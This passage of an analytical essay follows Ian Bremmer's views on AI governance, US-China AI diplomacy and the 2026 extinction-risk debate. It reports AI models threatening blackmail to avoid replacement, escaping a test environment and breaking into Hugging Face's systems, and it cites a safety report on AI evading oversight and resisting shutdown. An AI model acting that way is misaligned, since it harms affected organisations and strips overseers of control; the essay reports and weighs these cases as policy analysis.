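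Bremmer also came to see the rivalry as wider than AI. In his 2024 "State of the World" speech, excerpted in GZERO Media's *AI and clean energy are reshaping the US-China rivalry*, he contrasted America's lead in AI with China's lead in electric vehicles, solar, wind and next-generation nuclear power. "If we don't want to work with the Chinese, it won't stop them," he said. At Davos he raised the possibility that China would dominate energy while the United States dominated AI. Top Risks 2026 ranked China's advantage in energy technology second, under the title "Overpowered". This complicates the bargaining because AI runs on electricity, and limits on chips would restrain the United States without reducing China's advantage in energy.

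Other countries might also want to buy technology from both the United States and China. Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and other AI inputs. In August 2026 Bremmer called it "good" and "overdue", according to GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), but doubted it was wise to tie it to a choice between American and Chinese technology. Many governments were already wary of depending on the United States, and Trump's policies might not last.

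### Confrontation with a telephone line

At Davos in January 2026, Bremmer warned that without progress between Washington and Beijing the world would face an "AI Cuban missile crisis type moment", according to GZERO Media's *Will AI change the balance of power in the world?* The comparison is partly hopeful, because the 1962 crisis led the United States and the Soviet Union to set up a hotline the following year.

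In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to something similar without a crisis. After Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel in a one-page statement with little detail. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

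Two days later, on 28 September, Bremmer explained in a Quick Take why the two countries seemed to be heading for confrontation instead of cooperation (GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough*).

Events in November supported both views. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on chips that same week, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. *Trump, Xi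 signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a hug and warm words between the leaders, though the disputes over chips remained.

Bremmer and Suleyman's 2023 argument explains the autumn agreements better than Bremmer's later talk of confrontation. They had said that the two governments might cooperate where it did not affect their relative position, and a crisis line and a promise about military decisions both fit that description. Neither government accepted a limit on the models it could build or agreed to inspections. In June, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that he saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between them, and the autumn agreements did not provide one.

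Bremmer's November interview with Ben Buchanan, GZERO Media's *The high stakes of the global AI race* (2026), also covered why democracies find it especially hard to control AI. The problem already existed in 2023, when Bremmer and Suleyman thought Beijing might be able to control its AI companies because it had tied them into the state, while Western governments probably could not. If so, a treaty would bind Chinese companies more reliably than Western ones. The American order that shut down Anthropic's models in June 2026 suggests that Bremmer and Suleyman underestimated Washington's power to halt a company, though halting one for a few weeks is easier than enforcing a treaty for years.

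### Companies that write their own rules

One published letter objected that the essay ignored existing policy work, which is partly fair. Bremmer and Suleyman did mention the G7's talks on AI, the European Union's draft law, Britain's voluntary approach and the pledges seven developers made that July, and judged all of them inadequate. But they left out the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019, and the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's members adopted in 2021. The omission matters because they called for "starting from scratch". In their defence, neither text is legally binding, and companies signed neither. Their article for F&D that December listed more official efforts, then argued that agreement on the need for regulation was only a beginning.

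A more serious problem is that companies that help make the rules may shape them to suit themselves. Bremmer and Suleyman told governments to guard against "regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control its regulator, and pointed to the states' veto as a safeguard. But they did not say who would choose the companies' representatives, which decisions would exclude them, or what they would have to disclose. A veto is also little help to officials who rely on the companies to tell them what a model can do.

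Finance is an awkward precedent here too. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote in F&D that the best industry regulation "has always worked collaboratively with the commercial sector". Yet before the 2008 financial crisis, international banking rules let large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed, and many turned out to have far too little. Bremmer and Suleyman also said that the people who control AI have little incentive to regulate themselves. Their best reply is that governments cannot write workable rules without knowledge that the companies hold. That justifies making companies hand over information, but it does not obviously justify giving them a role in governing AI.

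Suleyman had a personal stake in that question. Inflection was one of the seven developers behind the July pledges, as the essay disclosed, and an established company can gain from licences and safety tests that a smaller rival cannot afford. Suleyman and Bremmer wrote that oversight of the most important companies need not stifle start-ups. Some of their proposals would also have cost Inflection money, above all the demand that developers prove their systems safe. Bremmer introduced Suleyman to viewers as "my good friend". In March 2024 Suleyman joined Microsoft, a partner of Bremmer's media firm, to run its consumer AI business.

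### What governments had built by late 2026

The scientific panel exists, and Bremmer served on the UN body that recommended it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, appointed him to the 39-member advisory body on AI in October 2023. Its members included executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and two Chinese scholars, which made it close to the mixed forum Bremmer had asked for. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue among governments, but not an international agency with powers of its own.

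The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The United States voted against appointing those members in February 2026. As Bremmer and Suleyman had proposed, the panel can assess evidence but cannot tell governments what to do. Its remit excludes military uses, however, and they had argued that nobody can cleanly separate those from civilian ones. By the time of their F&D article, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, had also called for a similar body.

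In GZERO Media's *AI is moving too fast for the world to keep up* (2026), a clip from a September interview for Bremmer's programme, Guterres called AI the "most challenging" issue facing humanity and warned that an unchecked race between the United States and China would end in catastrophe. Two months later in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

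Companies did get a place at summits, and in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen of them, including one from China, signed voluntary safety commitments. Bremmer and Suleyman had said that voluntary pledges were no substitute for binding rules. By January 2025 the companies were losing the US government as a partner in governing AI. Days after Trump repealed Biden's executive order, Nick Clegg, who was leaving his job as Meta's head of global affairs, told the Davos panel that he did not know what would become of the American AI safety institute. He thought Meta might have to submit to tests by foreign institutes instead.

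Nobody has created a Geotechnology Stability Board. The new line between Washington and Beijing could do a small part of the board's work by letting the two governments talk during an emergency, but it includes no companies or other countries and carries no power to order a model's removal. In August 2026 Bremmer devoted a Quick Take to why, as GZERO Media's *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026) puts it, "almost nobody" was governing AI.

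Bremmer has kept to the plan's main idea. "It can't just be the tech companies. It can't just be the US government," he said in an "ask ian" video from GZERO Media, again comparing AI with nuclear weapons and financial crises. He argued that American rules alone would not work because start-ups already widely use Chinese models, which are cheaper and increasingly competitive. This also makes his proposed bargain harder to strike, because he and Suleyman hoped in 2023 that Beijing would help restrict openly available models, and China could now lose customers by doing so.

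## Bremmer's response to extinction warnings and calls to slow AI, 2025 and 2026

Bremmer and Suleyman's plan considered the possibility that a model escapes control, but it dealt mostly with what governments, companies and criminals would do with AI. Daniel Kokotajlo worries more about what AI would do by itself. He left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). Bremmer interviewed him for his weekly television programme, GZERO World, and the podcast version, *OpenAI whistleblower Daniel Kokotajlo on superintelligence and existential risk of AI* (GZERO World, 2025), came out on 17 May 2025.

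They discussed AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project had just published. In it, companies ignore safety as they race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the scenario ends with superintelligent AI causing either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

GZERO Media's *AI superintelligence is coming. Should we be worried?* introduces the interview by asking whether companies are racing recklessly or the world can still avoid the worst case. In the podcast notes, GZERO also asks what happens when the line between people and machines disappears. It acknowledges that AI 2027 "reads like science fiction" but calls it concerning because its writers know current research at first hand. This publicity quotes Kokotajlo and not Bremmer, so it is evidence that Bremmer gave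 the forecast a serious hearing, but not of how much of it he believed.

Kokotajlo said that "humanity in general mostly fixes problems after they happen", but that it can't wait until after it has lost control of an army of superintelligences to fix that problem. Bremmer had predicted in 2023 that effective regulation would come only after a crisis. If Kokotajlo is right, regulation would then come too late for the most important case, a loss of control over superintelligence. In GZERO Media's *An OpenAI insider warns of the reckless race to AI dominance*, Kokotajlo also said that control over such systems must not go to "one man or one tiny group of people". Bremmer could easily agree, having published "The Technopolar Paradox" four days before the podcast.

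Bremmer disagreed more openly with Tristan Harris. In GZERO World's *The Dangers of Unchecked AI* (2025), the television version of their conversation, Harris said AI is not a tool like a hammer. He asked viewers to imagine a hammer that could think about hammers, invent better ones and copy itself. Bremmer answered that AI was not doing such things on its own. He called it a tool in the sense that it responds to incentives programmed into it "by people with profit motives, with business models". Harris later mentioned tests in which a model threatened to blackmail a company leader who planned to replace it.

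A month later, at Davos, Bremmer worried about society as well as the rivalry with China. GZERO Media reported that he warned of a widening gap between haves and have-nots, and of the migration and radicalism that might follow.

### "Increasingly convinced that they are right"

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter to the US government. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, and they asked the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment.

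Bremmer discussed both events in his Quick Take of 31 August. He pointed out that OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and compared this to the "paperclip problem", a thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips pursues that goal so single-mindedly that it does terrible damage. He then turned to the employees and others, such as Bill Gates, who wanted the government to slow AI down. "I'm increasingly convinced that they are right," he said in the passage GZERO Media published, but he added that this didn't mean a slowdown would happen.

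He said he was doubtful because political leaders lack the expertise, the companies are unwilling to regulate themselves, and China shows no sign of pausing.

Bremmer's position changed, but less than it first appears. When he dismissed a pause in his 2025 talk with Harris, he may have meant that it was politically hopeless. He still thought so in August, but added that the people asking for a slowdown had a good case. It is unclear how much he was endorsing. GZERO Media describes the employees as urging the government to slow development, whereas Fortune describes a request for tools that would make pacing possible, which someone could support without wanting a slowdown yet.

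His reasons are about feasibility, and some are stronger than others. Ignorance in Washington makes a well-designed slowdown unlikely, but in June the same government issued the order that shut down Anthropic's models. The companies are reluctant because one that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, which is why their own staff appealed to the state. The rivalry with China is the most serious obstacle. Kokotajlo's team has since proposed a way round it in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox describe a verified deal in which the two countries ban runaway "intelligence explosions", so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of safety work. The scenario describes what Kokotajlo's team thinks should happen, so it does not answer Bremmer's prediction about what will happen.

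### The alarm of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, for three years at Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence that could improve itself. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that his announcement drew more than 110 million views within days.

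The post spread further after Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed it. The team works on making AI systems do what people intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His post appears in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026).

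Researchers call such a number a p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios and Alexander collected several of these estimates, which do not all measure the same thing.

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | Human extinction |
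| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | About 80% | AI killing everyone |
| Over half of 1,580 AI researchers | At least 10% | Extinction, or equally permanent and severe disempowerment |

Accounts can differ even on one person's figure. Axios gives Hinton's range as 10% to 20%, while Alexander quotes him as saying 10% to 50%.

Gunitsky (2026), a political scientist like Bremmer, explains in *We're all going to die?* why these figures should not be read as odds. He distinguishes risk, where the distribution of outcomes is known, as in a lottery, from uncertainty, where it is not. There is no set of past AI takeovers from which to calculate a probability, so the percentages express how confident somebody feels. Gunitsky still thinks the danger is worth discussing even if the odds are minuscule, because the consequences are so large.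 According to Axios, people inside a laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but the public hears it as it would hear a one-in-ten chance that a plane will crash.

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Axios added that some agents had recently acted autonomously and maliciously, the kind of behaviour that worried Bremmer in August.

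Politicians and executives responded within days. Senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's words "scary as hell" but thought a pause impossible because China would not join it. On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for cooperation between laboratories and between countries. Osterhout reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed within a couple of hours. These statements count a little against Bremmer's claim, made less than two weeks earlier, that the companies would not restrain themselves. But the statements themselves had not yet delayed any model, and Anthropic released the more capable Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

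### Bremmer's replies

Bremmer first responded with a jibe about a day after Coxon's post, writing on X that he was surprised Coxon could reach such a definitive conclusion "after six weeks on the job". If he meant Coxon's time at Anthropic, he left out the rest of the three years. The reply also didn't answer Hubinger, who has led a safety team at Anthropic and had backed Coxon the day before.

It seems inconsistent with the Quick Take of 31 August, in which Bremmer had sided with more than a thousand people who do similar work. But the July letter called for a policy, while Coxon accused two companies of irresponsibility and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Bremmer could support the policy and still find the forecast overconfident.

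He returned to the subject several times over the next two weeks. In *The AI risks being ignored* (2026), a GZERO Media Quick Take of 14 September, he explains why the AI risks in the headlines "may not be the ones worth worrying about". Two days later he published a column, *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* (2026), which GZERO Media describes as an analysis of the recent wave of doomsday rhetoric. According to its subtitle, the answer depends on whom you ask, and when.

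The fullest statement of his ranking came on 18 September in GZERO Media's *AI is changing the doomsday equation* (2026), which introduces a video in which Bremmer explains the issue to a general audience. According to the introduction, AI "probably isn't going to end the world on its own", and the bigger risk may be that it helps people trigger a catastrophe they cannot control. This is a worry about catastrophic misuse, in which people use AI to cause mass harm.

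On 20 September Bremmer discussed the main example, biological weapons, with Annie Jacobsen, a journalist who writes about weapons and war. GZERO Media's *How AI could make the next global catastrophe easier* (2026) presents their interview as an examination of the growing threat from these weapons. They asked whether safeguards can keep up as AI makes sophisticated scientific knowledge easier to obtain. Bremmer had made much the same point about smallpox in 2023.

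Bremmer took part in a panel during the UN General Assembly on 24 September. GZERO Media's *The real risk of AI is how humans use it* (2026) again says only that the biggest risks "may" lie in how people choose to use AI. By 28 September he had returned to politics with a Quick Take that GZERO Media describes as partly about why AI was producing both economic optimism and a growing backlash.

### Slowing AI while fearing people more

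If the main danger is people misusing AI, it is not obvious why AI development should slow down. The usual remedies for misuse are to restrict who can use a model, check what it will answer, and control the materials needed to make a weapon. Bremmer's 2023 argument about cheap copying implies that slowing frontier development does nothing about a model someone has already downloaded.

The break-in at Hugging Face makes the problem sharper. In August, Bremmer used the paperclip problem, in which a system causes harm while pursuing a goal nobody meant to be harmful, to show why the lack of governance had become untenable. The paperclip problem is an example of loss of control, the danger that comes second in the September descriptions.

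Still, the two positions can be compatible. A slower pace would help against misuse of *future* models by giving governments, laboratories and vaccine makers longer to prepare before the next jump in ability. It would also give researchers more time to work on keeping systems under control. Someone unsure which danger is worse could support a slower pace for both reasons.

Bremmer may also think misuse is the more likely danger and still want to slow AI down because extinction would be permanent. That would fit the precautionary principle in his plan with Suleyman. In September he said only that AI would "probably" not cause extinction on its own, which leaves room for a level of risk that would be intolerable in any other industry.

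His exchange with Harris suggests another, less satisfactory way to reconcile them. If AI is a tool that responds to its makers' incentives, then a company that releases an agent it cannot control has also *used* AI badly, and loss of control becomes one more human failure. But a ranking that counts every accident as human use is true by definition, so it would no longer help a government decide whether to spend its next dollar on screening DNA orders or on research into models that deceive their overseers.

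So Bremmer can consistently back a slowdown while putting misuse first, provided he also gives loss of control substantial weight. His August remarks suggest that he does, but the descriptions of his September appearances, taken alone, suggest that he gives it rather little.

### Whether extinction should come first

The mathematician Timothy Gowers offers a simple reason to put extinction near the top. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, had just joined the advisory panel of a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. Suppose, he writes, that they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%. With a little over eight billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

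0.001 × 8.2 billion ≈ 8.2 million.

Counting future generations would make the figure far larger. Gowers does not claim to know how worried he should be, but he argues that the high stakes make it worth finding out. Until recently he worried more about climate change. He reports that the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, thinks an international treaty to slow AI would do far more good than mathematics, at least in the short term.

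The weak point in Gowers's argument is the 0.1%, a hypothetical figure that nobody has measured. The same arithmetic can also favour Bremmer's ranking. If safeguards cut the probability of an engineered pandemic that would kill a billion people by one percentage point, they would save ten million lives in expectation, more than the mathematicians in Gowers's example would. Which danger deserves priority therefore depends on how much anyone can do about each, not only on p(doom).

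Sebastian Benthall, who writes the blog Digifesto, thinks the attention to extinction risk is misplaced. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) uses a standard formula in which risk is the product of a hazard, the exposure (the value of what is at stake) and the vulnerability of what is exposed. For extinction, the exposure is every human life from some point in the next decade until the sun burns out. He accepts that this is "a lot of exposure" but says that much more mundane harms are far more likely. He also objects that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard, and notes that the warnings have returned just as AI companies prepare to sell shares to the public.

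Benthall's conclusion does not follow from his formula. When one factor is that large, the product can be large even if the hazard is improbable. He has to show that the probability is tiny or rely on his point about vagueness, which is the better argument. A regulator cannot act on "AI" in general and has to know which system might do what.

Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, comes closer to Bremmer. Writing for the technology site VentureBeat, he says he worries less about AI killing all humanity than about some people using it "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". Oppression belongs on that list. It is easy to overlook in a debate about deaths because a government could use AI to keep itself in power, perhaps permanently, while killing few people.

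Alexander answers the more cynical version of the complaint, that companies talk about extinction to advertise their products, distract from present harms or get rules that shut out competitors. The 2024 survey in the table above covered researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in technology. Coxon and Kokotajlo gave up or risked large sums when they left. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but sincere warnings can still draw too much attention away from other dangers. Bremmer continued to cover misuse during the alarm, broadcasting an interview about biological weapons.

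There is a strong case for devoting serious money and attention to extinction risk, and AI researchers largely support it. The case for putting it ahead of misuse is weaker, because it needs evidence about what would reduce each danger, and neither Gowers nor Benthall provides any.

### Accepting harm

On 7 October Bremmer devoted an "ask ian" video to a comment by Sam Altman. According to GZERO Media's *AI, capitalism, and who pays the price* (2026), Altman had said that the public needs to accept that AI will cause harm, because the benefits outweigh the costs.

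Bremmer has never disputed the size of AI's benefits. In *The geopolitics of AI*, he said he had no concern about the upside because so much money and effort were already going into it. But the 2023 plan put the burden of proof on developers, which is hard to reconcile with asking the public to accept harm in advance. Altman's reasoning works best for harms that a society can count, compensate and learn from, such as road deaths. It does not apply to extinction, which would end the benefits too.

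The November interview with Ben Buchanan again tied superintelligence to Bremmer's usual subject, competition between states. GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* (2026) lists among its topics the geopolitical stakes of superintelligence, the growing risks of AI development, and what winning the race would even mean.

On 30 November, Bremmer (2026) focused on people who survive AI and live with it every day. In *How AI is changing what it means to be human*, he said that governments, companies, schools and families were all struggling to keep pace. He asked these groups how far people want to integrate AI into themselves as it overtakes them at intellectual tasks, and whether people are ready for what that could do to their identities and thinking. He also asked what happens if AI frees people from productive work, when so much of their money, status and use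 of time depends on having a job.

He warned that if society ignores these questions, "we are in service to the technology". That would be a kind of loss of control, even if no system escaped or deceived anybody, because people would gradually give up their habits of thought and work for the sake of convenience. He had described a similar decline in January, but had linked it only to companies that exploit their customers. In November he no longer limited it to those companies, and even an AI that was safe, honest and free of advertising could have the same effect.
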